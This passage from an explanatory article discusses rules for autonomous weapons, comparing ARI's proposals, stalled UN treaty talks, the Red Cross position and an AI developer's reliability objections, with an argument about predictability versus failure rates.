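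ARI wants American law to go further. Its proposed five-second minimum for a human decision would exempt defensive systems that must react quickly, and commanders could waive it. ARI also proposes that developers document an AI system's training data, known failure modes and suitable uses before the Pentagon can buy it. Such documentation might have revealed that Maven had been trained on images of the wrong region.

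No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. According to Anews, the group will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported binding rules, Khaama Press reports, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

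The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. In its 2021 position, it treated autonomous weapons as unpredictable if nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects.

| Rule or proposal | Failure rate | Predictability | A person's judgement |
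|---|---|---|---|
| British law on self-driving vehicles | At least as safe as careful drivers, but no number | Draft principles require predictable driving | Not required while the vehicle drives itself |
| American directive on weapons | Designers must minimise failures, but no number | Realistic testing | "Appropriate levels" |
| ARI's proposals | None | Known failure modes documented before purchase | At least five seconds, with exceptions |
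| Red Cross proposals | None | Required | Required, with no autonomous attacks on people |

A predictability rule can be worth having even when it favours the weapon that fails more often. Suppose one weapon attacks the wrong target 2 percent of the time, but only in fog, and another does so 1 percent of the time in conditions that nobody can identify. A commander can avoid almost all of the first weapon's mistakes by not using it in fog, but he has no similar way to avoid the second weapon's mistakes. If he has to fight in all weather, though, the second weapon will make half as many mistakes, and banning it would lead to more deaths.

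A requirement for human judgement is harder to defend on the basis of error rates, because it would apply even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. Its supporters need other reasons, such as the chance that a person will refuse to fire on a crowd, or the claim that letting a machine choose whom to kill is disrespectful to those people. These reasons apply much more to weapons that target people than to weapons that shoot down missiles.

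Some AI developers have objected to autonomous weapons because of doubts about their reliability. ARI reports that in a 2026 contract dispute, the Pentagon refused to accept limits that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to keep. In February of that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he said such weapons might one day be important for national defence. His objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough, but the Red Cross would still object to machines that target people. A developer who relies on Amodei's argument will eventually have to say what failure rate is low enough and for whom.
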